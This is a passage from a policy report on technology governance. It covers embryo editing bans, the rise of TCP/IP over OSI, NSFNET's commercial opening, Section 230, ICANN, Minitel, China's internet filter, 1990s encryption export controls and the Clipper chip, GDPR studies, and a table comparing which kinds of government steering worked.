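Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, treat cloning as an apparent exception to their view that people cannot refuse a useful technology for long. They argue, convincingly, that this is because cloning would take decades, perhaps centuries, to give anyone a competitive advantage. A country that had cloned its best physicist in 1998 would now have a 28-year-old who might not be interested in physics. Infertile couples also have IVF and donated eggs or sperm, which are far safer than cloning, since cloned animals often die before or soon after birth. Around 2001, a few doctors and a religious sect announced plans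 to clone people. The sect claimed in 2002 that a cloned baby had been born but never produced any evidence.

Embryo editing is a better test because one man with a small team showed it was possible. No one has openly repeated it in the eight years since. Denis Rebrikov, a geneticist in Moscow, said in 2019 that he wanted to implant edited embryos. Russia's health ministry called this premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. The bans are part of the reason no one has repeated it, but fear of harming a child would have held most doctors back anyway. There could also have been births that nobody knows about, since an edited child looks like any other and it was a reporter who exposed Dr He.

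The start-ups' behaviour is better evidence that the law matters to them. Manhattan Genomics lobbied to revise the American restriction, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive was considering the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in the 2020 survey whose bans have possible exceptions. Companies would not go to this trouble if they could ignore the rules.

A related treatment shows that doctors with a working method and willing patients can get around a national ban. Some women have faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and pass them on through their eggs. A clinic can move the mother's main DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. Daughters would pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the American restriction covers this treatment too. In 2016 John Zhang, a New York fertility doctor, revealed that he had done it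 for a Jordanian couple by implanting the embryo in Mexico. Britain had legalised the treatment in 2015 under case-by-case licences, and in 2025 doctors there reported that eight babies had been born. Britain's detailed rules gave families access to a treatment that is banned in America, and the British regulator knows who the children are.

The American restrictions also affect who does the research. Federal money cannot pay for research that creates or destroys human embryos, according to The Washington Post's *DNA editing of human embryos reignites debate over designer babies*. Nucleus Genomics, which sells embryo screening and wants to offer editing, will fund the next stage of Egli's work, so much of the evidence on safety will come from people who hope to sell the product.

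Estimates of when embryo editing will be ready differ widely. Berry thought a well-funded team could implant an edited embryo abroad within one to two years, while Amato said in 2025 that the technology was three to five years from clinical use. The three organisations behind the proposed halt expect the safety research to take much more than a decade. The American restriction lapses unless Congress renews it with each spending bill. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its draft, and the full committee put it back a few weeks later.

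## The internet: its protocols, commercial opening and national control

The US government funded the internet's development for more than twenty years before having to decide how far to control it. During part of that time, it also told its agencies to buy a rival system.

### Packets and protocols

A traditional telephone network held a line open between two people for their whole call, even while neither spoke. *Packet switching* instead cuts a message into packets that can take different routes, and the receiving computer puts them back together. A *protocol* is the set of rules computers follow when they exchange data. The internet's two basic protocols are known together as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) puts an address on each packet, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) checks that the packets arrive. A packet usually carries up to about 1,460 bytes of a message, so a 7,000-byte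 email travels as five packets. If one goes missing, the sender's computer sends it again. The protocols are open, meaning that anyone can read the specifications for free and build a product that follows them.

### TCP/IP against the official standard

In 1969 the Defense Department's research agency, ARPA, set up the first packet-switched network, the ARPANET. Leiner, Cerf and colleagues (1999) explain in *A Brief History of the Internet* that the ARPANET's original protocol assumed a single, reliable network. Bob Kahn of ARPA wanted to connect the ARPANET to radio and satellite networks, which lose packets, so in 1973 he and Vint Cerf began designing what became TCP/IP to carry data across networks of any kind.

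The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as its standard in 1980. *NCP/TCP Transition Plan* (Postel, 1981) gave all of the roughly 200 computers on the ARPANET until 1 January 1983 to convert, with relay machines to translate in the meantime. On that day ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol, so its contractors had to convert to stay connected.

Governments elsewhere mostly opposed the internet protocols, which they saw as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). They backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of standards that an international committee began drafting in 1978. Its supporters wanted computers from any manufacturer to be able to exchange data, which would also reduce the dominance of IBM and the state telephone monopolies.

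The American government joined them in 1985, when the Defense Department accepted advice to move gradually to OSI. The department had a long-standing policy of using civilian standards where they met its needs, as Postel (1985) noted. From August 1990 federal agencies had to specify OSI protocols in their contracts for network products. The government dropped the requirement five years later, in NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995).

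OSI, the official choice, lost partly because the requirement to buy it was weak. The *Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP)* (1991) from NIST, the federal standards institute, let agencies buy other network products as well "for the indefinite future", and agency heads could grant waivers. An agency could therefore comply by buying OSI products and still buy TCP/IP products for its work. NIST itself acknowledged that fewer OSI products were on sale.

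OSI was also slow and expensive. IEEE Spectrum's *OSI* describes how anyone interested could help draft the standard, including IBM, whose representatives skilfully steered the discussion to suit the company. Computer scientists wanted each packet to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a fixed path for each connection, so the committee included both. Companies then had to buy the specifications on paper, one copy at a time.

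TCP/IP cost almost nothing to adopt, because the American government had already paid for it. ARPA funded the University of California, Berkeley, to build it into a version of the Unix operating system that many computer scientists used. In 1985 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds American research, required TCP/IP on its new university network, NSFNET. Universities that took NSF money for a connection had to open it to all qualified users on campus. Each new user made the network more useful to others, which gave them more reason to choose TCP/IP.

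By the time a federal panel re-examined the OSI requirement in 1994, engineers in government and industry had long been "voting with their designs" (Bradner 1994, *Not Just GOSIP Anymore*) by choosing TCP/IP. The federal government had required OSI but funded TCP/IP, and the funding had more effect. TCP/IP was also in daily use while committees were still arguing over OSI, so its designers could find faults and fix them.

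ARPA converted its whole network to TCP/IP in little more than a year in the early 1980s, but the protocols soon became as hard to change as Collingridge would have predicted. IPv4 allows about 4.3 billion addresses, far too few for today's devices, and engineers defined a replacement, IPv6, in the mid-1990s. IPv6 carried about 1% of traffic in 2013, and even in 2025 only about half of Google's users connected over it.

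### Opening the network to business

NSFNET had a fast central network, or *backbone*, that linked regional networks across the country. NSF let these networks use it for free, but only for research and education.

In 1990, a company in Boston could not send a sales order to a customer in San Francisco over the NSF backbone without breaking the ban on commercial traffic, even if both belonged to networks that met there. The packets needed another route, and in 1991 three commercial networks linked up directly to provide one. The ban gave companies a reason to build their own long-distance networks, and according to Vermeer, NSF intended its policies to encourage this.

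Kahin (1990), in *Commercialization of the Internet*, reported on a workshop at Harvard and warned that NSF's free backbone drew away the customers that private networks needed. NSF was paying less than $3 million of the backbone's annual cost of about $10 million. The State of Michigan paid $1 million, and IBM and the telephone company MCI contributed the rest in services. Kahin suggested giving the subsidy to the backbone's users instead, so that they could buy service from any company.

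Sources disagree about when the ban on commercial traffic ended. An NSF web page dated the change to March 1991, but the policy NSF issued in June 1992 still ruled out most for-profit use (NSF, 1992). Curran (2015), in *AUP revision to allow commercial traffic*, says there were significant changes in both 1991 and 1992. In late 1992 Congress also allowed NSF to support networks that carried substantial traffic for other purposes, provided this helped research.

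According to Merit Network's *Retiring the NSFNET Backbone Service* (2019), before closing the backbone, NSF chose companies in 1994 to run the exchange points where private networks would connect. It also did roughly what Kahin had suggested, giving the regional networks shrinking grants to buy connections from private companies. The backbone shut down on 30 April 1995, ending the last restrictions on commercial traffic.

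This handover was intended, as a federal plan of May 1989 had called for industry to eventually supply the network services. But the planners did not foresee how large the commercial internet would become. *Happy Birthday, Backbone* (Kende, 2015) puts the number of users in 1995 at 16 million, and there are now about 6 billion. Much of the growth came from the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had developed at CERN, a European physics laboratory. The planners also did not want the later consolidation of internet providers, which has led some people to argue that the internet has lost its early competitive character.

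### The liability shield and the decency rules

In 1995 a New York court ruled that Prodigy, an online service, could be liable for a defamatory message a user posted. Prodigy removed offensive posts, and the court reasoned that this made it a publisher, like a newspaper. Four years earlier another court had cleared a rival, CompuServe, which did not review what it carried. A company could therefore reduce its legal risk by not moderating its users' posts.

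Two members of Congress, Chris Cox and Ron Wyden, wrote what became Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act to reverse this. Under it, an online service is not the publisher of what other people post, and services that remove material in good faith are protected. It does not cover federal crimes or copyright. Senator James Exon wanted to make it a crime to send indecent material to children or display it where they could see it. Cox and Wyden had offered their section as an alternative to Exon's proposal, but the law that President Clinton signed in February 1996 contained both.

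The Supreme Court struck down the decency rules in June 1997 because they would also have stopped adults from seeing material they had a right to see. Section 230 survived, and that November a federal appeals court interpreted it very broadly. Someone had posted fake advertisements on America Online for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who received death threats. The court held that America Online was not liable even if it had known about the posts and was slow to remove them.

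Cox and Wyden intended Section 230 to protect companies that moderated content, and its text states that Congress wanted to keep the internet largely free of regulation. Congress intended to pass this protection together with the decency rules. The text did not settle whether a company would still be protected after it received a complaint.

The effect of Section 230 is harder to measure than its supporters suggest. It clearly changed what a victim can do about a harmful post, but the large platforms would probably exist without it. The law professor Anupam Chander argued in 2014 that light liability was a main reason American companies came to dominate the web. But YouTube grew enormously under American copyright law, which requires sites to take down infringing material when the owner complains. The EU adopted a similar rule for illegal content generally in 2000, and Europeans use the same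 large platforms as Americans. Silicon Valley also had far more venture capital than Europe.

Congress removed the protection for some cases involving sex trafficking in 2018, and members of both parties have proposed repealing the rest. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to check users' ages, which revives part of what Exon wanted nearly thirty years ago.

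### Private leadership and ICANN

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead, and another was that governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade. The next year Congress barred new taxes on internet access for three years. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2016.

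The policy was difficult to apply to the domain name system, which turns names such as rand.org into the numeric addresses that computers use. The system is one of the internet's few chokepoints because it depends on one master list of endings, such as .com and .fr, and whoever controls that list could cut a whole country's websites off from most users. In the 1990s Jon Postel, the computer scientist who had written the 1981 conversion plan, managed the addresses under a government contract, and the company Network Solutions had a monopoly on registering .com names.

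In January 1998 Postel asked the operators of eight of the computers that publish the master list to copy it from his machine instead of the one at Network Solutions. They did, and the government made him reverse the change. The episode showed that the system depended on personal trust as much as on law. That autumn a non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), took over the work under an agreement with the Commerce Department.

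The government planned to withdraw by September 2000 but did not do so until October 2016. Until then it had the final say over changes to the master list, and other governments complained about this for years. Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance in 2013 increased the pressure on it to withdraw.

### Minitel

The French packet-switching pioneer Louis Pouzin designed Cyclades, a network that sent each packet independently. Cerf and Kahn drew on his design. The French telephone authority preferred fixed paths, and between 1975 and 1978 the government withdrew Cyclades' funding.

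The authority built Minitel instead. From the early 1980s it gave households a small screen and keyboard in place of the printed phone directory. People could look up numbers, book trains, check their bank accounts and chat, and from 1984 the charges for many services appeared on their phone bills. The authority passed most of this money to the companies that ran the services, which gave them a reliable way to get paid long before websites had one. By the mid-1990s there were about 6.5 million terminals and more than 20,000 services.

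Britain's Prestel, a similar system that opened in 1979, charged customers for the equipment and never had more than about 90,000 subscribers. The free terminals probably explain much of the difference.

Minitel also made the French slower to adopt the internet. In 1997 the prime minister, Lionel Jospin, warned that Minitel could hold back new technologies, and in 2000 about 14% of people in France used the internet, compared with 27% in Britain and 30% in Germany. By 2010 the figure was 77%, not far behind Britain and Germany. Minitel closed in 2012. The French had online services more than a decade before most other people, then adopted the internet a few years late, which was a reasonable tradeoff for the public. French industry gained less, because few other countries bought the system.

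### China's filtered internet

In March 2000 President Clinton joked that China's attempt to control the internet was like trying to "nail Jell-O to the wall". The Chinese government had already ordered in 1996, two years after the country connected to the internet, that all international traffic pass through gateways run by the telecommunications ministry. China had only 620,000 internet users at the first official count, in October 1997.

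Equipment at these gateways can block a site's numeric address or break a connection when it detects a forbidden word. It can also forge replies from the domain name system, so a request for a banned site returns a false address. The forgery works because the original system sent requests and replies unprotected. Vermeer suggests that a different early design might have made censorship harder.

Chinese law also does the opposite of Section 230. Since 2000, it has required online services to delete banned posts and report them to the authorities, so companies do most of the censorship at their own expense. The government later blocked Facebook, Twitter and most of Google's services, and Chinese companies supplied substitutes. More than a billion people in China now use the internet, which is strong evidence against the view that it would force political openness on any country that adopted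 it.

Filtering is harder to introduce late. When Russia tried to block the messaging service Telegram in 2018, it cut off millions of Amazon and Google addresses and disrupted unrelated businesses, while Telegram kept working. Russia lifted the ban in 2020, but has since bought better equipment and blocked much more.

China's internet filter works even though software that disguises traffic can easily get round it, because few people bother to use such software. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang tested one explanation for this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019). From November 2015 they followed about 1,800 students at two Beijing universities for 18 months, and gave a randomly chosen group free access to the uncensored internet. For four months, they also encouraged some of these students to read blocked foreign news sites, by sending them newsletters about the sites and quizzes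 that paid for correct answers about the news there.

Free access alone had almost no effect. Nearly half of the students never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on foreign news. Fear may have deterred some, but it doesn't explain why students who were already using the tool for other things ignored the news. Encouragement had a large effect, and students who received it kept reading foreign news after the payments stopped. They knew more about events that Chinese media had censored, trusted their government less and were more pessimistic about the economy. Some students told their roommates what they had learned, but the effect was small. Chen and Yang calculated that censorship could survive even if a large number of citizens gained free access.

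The results come from students in one city, who are better educated than most Chinese people and probably more curious about foreign news, so demand in the rest of the country may be even lower. The experiment also suggests that the filter works partly by keeping people from learning that they would value the content it blocks.

### Deciding, paying or declining to act

Government decisions about the internet worked when the government controlled something that people needed. ARPA could disconnect a computer that missed the 1983 deadline, and China's ministry ran the only network routes out of the country. The American government had no similar control over the market for network products, and its OSI rule bound even its own agencies only loosely.

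Public funding did the most to set the internet's direction, and it cost the government little because others added their own money. NSF spent about $200 million on the NSFNET programme from 1986 to 1995. By a very rough estimate in Kahin's workshop report, universities were spending seven to ten times as much each year on their campus networks as the backbone and regional networks cost together. Public funding can also succeed for years and still back a technology that loses, as it did with Minitel.

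After 1995, the American government declined to act on some internet issues but not others, although its policy is usually described as inaction. Congress had to pass Section 230 to stop courts from holding companies liable for what their users posted, and the government supervised ICANN for eighteen years. It also fought for control over encryption throughout the 1990s. But Congress never passed a general privacy law for companies.

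## The internet: encryption controls and data protection law

The 1997 policy of letting private companies lead on the internet did not cover encryption. For most of the 1990s the American government tried to keep people's encryption weak enough to break, or to hold a spare key to it, and by 2000 it had largely given up. The European Union has had more success with its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how companies use personal data since 2018. Both policies were fine-grained steering, because the internet would have developed anyway and the rules dealt with how it should work.

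### Keys and their length

Encryption scrambles a message so that only somebody with the right key, a secret number, can read it. An attacker can try every possible key, so longer keys are harder to break. A key of 40 binary digits, or *bits*, has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles the number. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker could try every 40-bit key in 18 minutes and every 56-bit key in a little over two years. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 10 billion trillion years.

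Until the 1970s hardly anyone in the United States outside government used encryption. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a tapped line, which is what an online shop and its customer need to do. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, worried that its targets would start using such methods. According to Vermeer, the agency tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding the research. In 1979 it began talks with universities, which accepted limited national security reviews of research. That consensus broke down as businesses came to need encryption.

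### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) described a voluntary programme with industry to make telephone calls more secure while still meeting the needs of the police. Its centrepiece was the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed for telephones.

1. The factory gave each chip its own permanent key. Two government agencies each kept half of a copy, and neither half was any use alone.
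2. When two people with Clipper phones spoke, the phones agreed on a new 80-bit key for that call and scrambled the conversation with it.
3. Each chip also sent a short block of data containing the key for the call, which the chip had scrambled with its permanent key.
4. Police with a wiretap order could record the call, get the two halves of the permanent key from the agencies, unscramble the block and then unscramble the conversation.

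The government adopted the scheme in February 1994 and chose the standards institute NIST and the Treasury to hold the keys, according to a chronology by EPIC, an American privacy group. Critics had already found basic problems with it. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze recalls people asking why criminals would choose a system that the government had said it could read, and how the agencies would protect the stored keys. Companies also wondered why they should buy special chips when ordinary software would soon do the job.

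Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the chip in 1994. A receiving chip checked the data block with a 16-bit checksum, so one random block in about 65,000 would pass. A user could program a computer to try random blocks until the chip accepted one. The call would then have strong encryption, and the police would find nothing useful in the block. The flaw mattered less than the lack of private buyers, since the government bought most of the telephones AT&T made with the chip.

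### Export limits

The government had more power over exports. American law classed encryption as a munition, so companies needed permission to sell it abroad, and ordinary software could generally get it only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. There was no limit on key length inside the United States, so Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everybody else.

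In August 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke the 40-bit version in eight days using spare time on about 120 computers. By early 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley could find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours. The government had by then offered to let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

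### Why the controls collapsed

The export rules could not keep encryption software in the country because it was easy to copy. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program with strong encryption, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. The rules also exempted books. In 1994 the State Department allowed the engineer Phil Karn to export a textbook containing encryption programs but not a disk with the same programs. PGP's supporters therefore printed its code as a book, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the pages to make a legal copy.

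Foreign companies and programmers could write their own encryption software despite US export limits. Two Australians wrote a free encryption library that web servers around the world used, and a 1999 George Washington University survey counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries other than the United States. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) noted the software industry's complaint that the limits covered fairly weak encryption that customers could easily get from foreign suppliers.

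Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program, argued that the licensing rules violated his freedom of speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals court panel in 1999. The government won a rehearing but then changed the rules, so the courts never settled the question in his case.

Meanwhile, banks, shops and hospitals were moving online and needed encryption that worked across borders. In 1996 the National Research Council, which advises the government, concluded that the benefits of wider use of encryption outweighed the drawbacks. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls.

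*A Milestone in Encryption Control* points out that historians have done little to measure how much each of these causes mattered. According to one account it cites, the White House gave up on key escrow, the plan for spare keys, because Congress would otherwise have ended it. The court rulings probably mattered least, because they came late and could still be appealed. Copying and foreign supply had already made the limits useless against anyone determined to have strong encryption, so American companies could argue that they were losing sales for nothing.

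In January 2000 the U.S. government let companies export encryption with keys of any length to private customers after a technical review (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Administration Implements Updated Encryption Export Policy*, 2000). It kept the power to review sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001).

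Vermeer thinks the limits very likely slowed the spread of strong encryption around the world while they lasted, although motivated users still got it. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how valuable that delay was, because what the agencies read in those years is secret. The harms are easier to see. American companies lost business, Americans adopted encryption more slowly, and many engineers stopped trusting the NSA.

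### Weak encryption in 2015

Engineers who designed web security in the 1990s had to include weak "export" modes so that an American server could talk to a foreign browser. After 2000 nobody needed these modes, but many servers still supported them.

In March 2015 researchers published FREAK, an attack that exploited this. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for instance by controlling the wireless network in a café. When the browser asks for a secure connection, the attacker changes the request to export mode, and the server answers with a 512-bit key of the type Diffie and Hellman's work had led to. Such keys have to be much longer than 128 bits to be safe, because an attacker can break them by factoring a large number instead of trying every key. A bug made many browsers accept the short key, which the attacker could break in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented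 computing power. Because some servers used the same key for a long time, the attacker could then read or alter traffic between the site and its visitors.

More than a third of secure websites were open to the attack, including those run by the White House and the NSA. Two months later a related attack, Logjam, affected about 8% of the million most popular websites. Vermeer adds that in 2023 researchers found a similar weakness in a radio standard that police and emergency services use. The export limits thus left flaws in American government systems that remained long after the limits ended.

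### New demands in Britain and the EU

Governments still want access to encrypted data, and they now direct their demands at the large companies that hold it. Apple's Advanced Data Protection feature keeps the keys to a customer's online backups on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot hand over the contents even under a court order. The British government sent Apple a secret *technical capability notice*, an order to keep the ability to help with investigations. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature in Britain instead of building a way to access the data.

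American officials objected, partly because the order might have exposed Americans' data. Britain later narrowed its demand to users in the UK, and Apple challenged that too (Constantin, 2026, *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order*). On 19 November 2026 the tribunal that hears such cases confirmed that the notice existed, which ministers had refused to do for almost two years. It has not yet ruled on whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that question is due in the first half of 2027 (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Customers outside Britain could still turn the feature on in late November (*UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice*, 2026).

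The British government argues that a judge can authorise police to search a criminal's home or open a parcel, and that online data should be no different. But a company that can open one customer's data can open everybody's, so a thief or a foreign spy may find the same way in. In 2024 American officials disclosed that hackers working for China had broken into telephone companies and copied information about court-ordered wiretaps. That is fairly strong evidence that systems built to give police access attract spies, though it does not show that every such system would fail.

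In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law, which opponents call "chat control", under which authorities could have ordered companies to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for images of child sexual abuse. Negotiators have provisionally removed end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read, from the proposal, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026). A temporary law lets companies scan unencrypted messages voluntarily until April 2028.

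Meister (2026), in *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase*, reports from leaked papers that EU governments want a permanent law allowing companies to scan any user's messages, while Parliament wants compulsory scanning limited to suspects. Breyer (2026), a campaigner against the law, reports in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have urged the EU to drop indiscriminate scanning. Talks between the two sides were due to end on 8 December 2026, but six days earlier they still disagreed on important points, according to Reuter (2026) in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*.

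### What the GDPR requires

The EU adopted the GDPR in 2016 and gave companies until 25 May 2018 to comply. It covers any information about an identifiable person. This can include the code in a *cookie*, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser and can use to recognise that visitor later.

A company needs a legal ground to use such data, for example that it needs the data to deliver an order or to obey another law. Advertisers who follow people from site to site generally have to rely on consent, which must be specific, informed and as easy to withdraw as to give. The person must actively agree, so a pre-ticked box does not count. People can also ask a company for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have the company correct or delete it.

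The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue, whichever is higher. The largest fine so far is the €1.2 billion that the Irish regulator imposed on Meta, Facebook's owner, in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States. Ireland handles many of the biggest cases because American technology companies have their European headquarters there. Other countries' regulators have often complained that the Irish regulator is slow and lenient, and in the Meta case they had to overrule it to get any fine imposed.

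The law also applies to companies elsewhere that sell to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. Some American newspapers responded in 2018 by blocking European readers. Many larger companies adopted similar data protection practices worldwide, and Brazil passed a similar law within months.

### Three studies of its effects

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, recorded the outside technology companies, such as those that place advertisements or count visitors, used by more than 27,000 leading websites. In the week after the EU's data protection law took effect, websites' use of these companies for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, so market concentration among suppliers rose by 17%.

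Suppose three suppliers serve 50, 30 and 20 websites. A standard index of concentration adds up the squares of their market shares, which gives 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If some websites drop the two smaller suppliers, leaving them with 24 and 11, total use falls by 15% and the index rises by about 16%, to 0.44. The largest supplier's market share grows even though it gains no websites.

Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely. This suggests that many websites dropped suppliers because they feared fines, then returned to them when few fines came.

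Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that the GDPR caused about a third of the apps to disappear and that launches of new apps fell by half in the following months. Using a model of how people choose apps and developers decide to launch them, they estimate that the law reduces the benefit people get from apps by about a third in the long run.

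These figures are probably too high. Nearly every app in the store was available to Europeans, so the study has no comparison group unaffected by the law, and Google was tightening its own requirements for apps at about the same time. The estimated loss to users also depends on how well developers can predict which apps will succeed. Halving the number of launches also halves the number of successes if developers cannot predict this, but if they can, the apps they abandon are mostly ones that few people would have used.

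*The effect of privacy regulation on the data industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) makes a better comparison, between visitors to European travel websites and visitors to those elsewhere, using data from a company that tracks them in many countries. The law reduced the number of people the company observed in Europe by 12.5%, but the company could track the remaining visitors for longer, and each was worth more to advertisers.

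Their explanation is that some people had already been protecting themselves by deleting their cookies. Suppose Anna and Ben each visit a travel site four times, and Ben deletes his cookies after every visit. The company's records show five people, one of whom came four times. If Ben instead refuses tracking, the records show only Anna, and the company can predict her behaviour more accurately because it no longer counts Ben as four different customers.

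### What nobody has measured

All three studies measure what happened to companies and their data, and none puts a value on privacy. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the law made apps less intrusive, but Janßen and colleagues leave this benefit out of their calculation of what users lost.

Goldberg, one of the three economists who studied website suppliers, explains that a website's recorded visitors can fall for two reasons. People may use the site as much as before, with fewer letting it record them, in which case the law is giving them privacy. Or fewer people may come, in which case the law is hurting the business. A company cannot easily tell which has happened from its own records.

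Valuing privacy is also hard because the price people put on it depends on whether they already have it. In an experiment that Alessandro Acquisti, Leslie John and George Loewenstein reported in 2013, some shoppers received an anonymous $10 gift card and could swap it for a $12 card that would link their purchases to their names. About half kept the anonymous card. Others received the $12 card first, and only about a tenth swapped it for the anonymous one.

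The share of visitors who agree to tracking may reflect the design of a website's consent pop-up more than the visitors' wishes. Midas Nouwens and colleagues checked pop-ups on popular British websites in 2020 and found that only about 12% met the law's basic conditions. They also found that removing the "reject" button from the first screen raised the share of people who consented by more than 20 percentage points.

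### The current revision

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to relax parts of the GDPR and the older rules on cookies, as part of a package that it said would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One proposal would have narrowed the definition of personal data to exclude some information that could identify a person.

The member states rejected that change in their October 2026 position, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. Their position would let websites set cookies without asking users when the cookies are needed to provide the service, measure the audience or keep a device secure, so people would see fewer banners. It would also let companies use sensitive data, such as health information, to develop AI systems, with safeguards. The European Parliament has not yet agreed its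 own position, and its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments on these subjects, according to the privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026). The existing rules apply until both institutions agree on a text.

### Copies and customers

A person abroad who wanted an encryption program could evade the export limits with a single copy. Companies that obeyed lost sales to foreign rivals, so they lobbied against the limits. The GDPR applies to any company that serves people in the EU, wherever it is based, so obeying it does not put a company at the same disadvantage to foreign competitors in Europe. The people the law protects also have a reason to report violations.

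A company can avoid the GDPR by leaving Europe, but that is usually too expensive. If a company earns a fifth of its worldwide revenue in Europe and keeps 30% of that as profit, leaving would cost it profit equal to 6% of its worldwide revenue every year. The maximum fine is 4%, and most companies that break the law never pay one.

A rule's effect depends more on whether it binds someone with customers to lose than on its subject. Britain's order led Apple to withdraw an encryption feature because Apple wants to keep selling phones there, though Britons can still encrypt their files with free software before uploading them. The GDPR has had little effect on Clearview AI, an American company that collected billions of photographs from the internet for a face recognition service. Regulators in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined it a total of about €90 million. Clearview has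 no office in the EU, says that the law does not apply to it, and has not paid.

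## Which kind of steering worked, at what stage, and why

The table sorts seventeen actions from the cases by how broad or detailed they were and by the stage of the technology, and gives short answers to the four questions about whether steering worked. Some of the answers are judgements that another reader could reasonably dispute. For the two electric-car policies, the stage listed is the petrol car's, because the policies aimed to replace it.

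| Action | Grain | Stage | Technology changed? | Change lasted? | Harm reduced? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof that new drugs are safe and work, 1938 and 1962 | Fine | Before each drug's use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Perhaps half as many new drugs per research dollar |
| Recombinant DNA safety rules, 1976 | Fine | Before use | Yes | Yes, though looser | Unknown | Some slower research |
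| Encryption export limits, to 2000 | Fine | First use | Slowed | No | Unknown (secret) | Lost sales, weak security until 2015 |
| China's internet filter, from 1996 | Fine | First use | Yes | Yes | Met the state's aim | Citizens know less |
| Crash safety standards, 1966 | Fine | Widespread | Yes | Yes | Yes, greatly | Dearer cars |
| Exhaust limits, 1970 | Fine | Widespread | Yes | Yes | Yes, greatly | A converter on every car |
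| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | Fine | Widespread | Yes | No, 14 months | Little | Public anger |
| GDPR, 2018 | Fine | Widespread | Partly | Partly | Not measured | Compliance, fewer apps |
| Halt on some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Coarse | Before use | Yes | Seven months, as planned | Unknown | Months of research |
| Bans on cloned or gene-edited babies | Coarse | Before use | Probably a little | So far | Probably | Small |
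| Public money for TCP/IP, from 1973 | Coarse | Before use | Yes | Yes | Not the aim | About $200 million for NSFNET |
| Orphan Drug Act, 1983 | Coarse | Before use | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some patients | Tax credits, high prices |
| Strictest controls on psychedelics, 1970 | Coarse | First use as medicines | Research did not restart | Decades | No | Decades of lost research |
| European halt on GM crops, 1998 | Coarse | First use | Yes | Yes, in effect | None shown | Less plant breeding |
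| Dutch street redesign, 1970s | Coarse | Widespread | Yes | Yes | Yes | Rebuilding, slower driving |
| California's electric-car quota, 1990 | Coarse | Widespread | Hardly, at first | Weakened, then revived | Little before the 2010s | Early models that lost money |
| Norway's electric-car tax breaks, from 1990 | Coarse | Widespread | Yes, after 2010 | So far | Yes | Tens of billions of kroner a year |

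### Late rules and early halts

Acting late worked better than the dilemma of control suggests. Seven of the actions concerned a technology in widespread use, and four of those lasted and clearly reduced harm: the crash standards, the exhaust limits, the Dutch streets and Norway's tax breaks. Of the ten earlier actions, only the drug-testing laws and the Orphan Drug Act did. But this comparison favours late action, because harm is much easier to measure once it has happened. Researchers can count road deaths before and after a rule, but not the outbreaks that laboratory rules may have prevented.

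Governments' delays also allowed decades of road deaths and lead poisoning, which the last column leaves out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which academics prepared at the request of the state's governor, cites internet governance, consumer products and energy policy as evidence that early policy windows matter. The seventeen actions support that claim if it means that acting early is cheaper, but not if it means that a government which misses its early chance will not get another.

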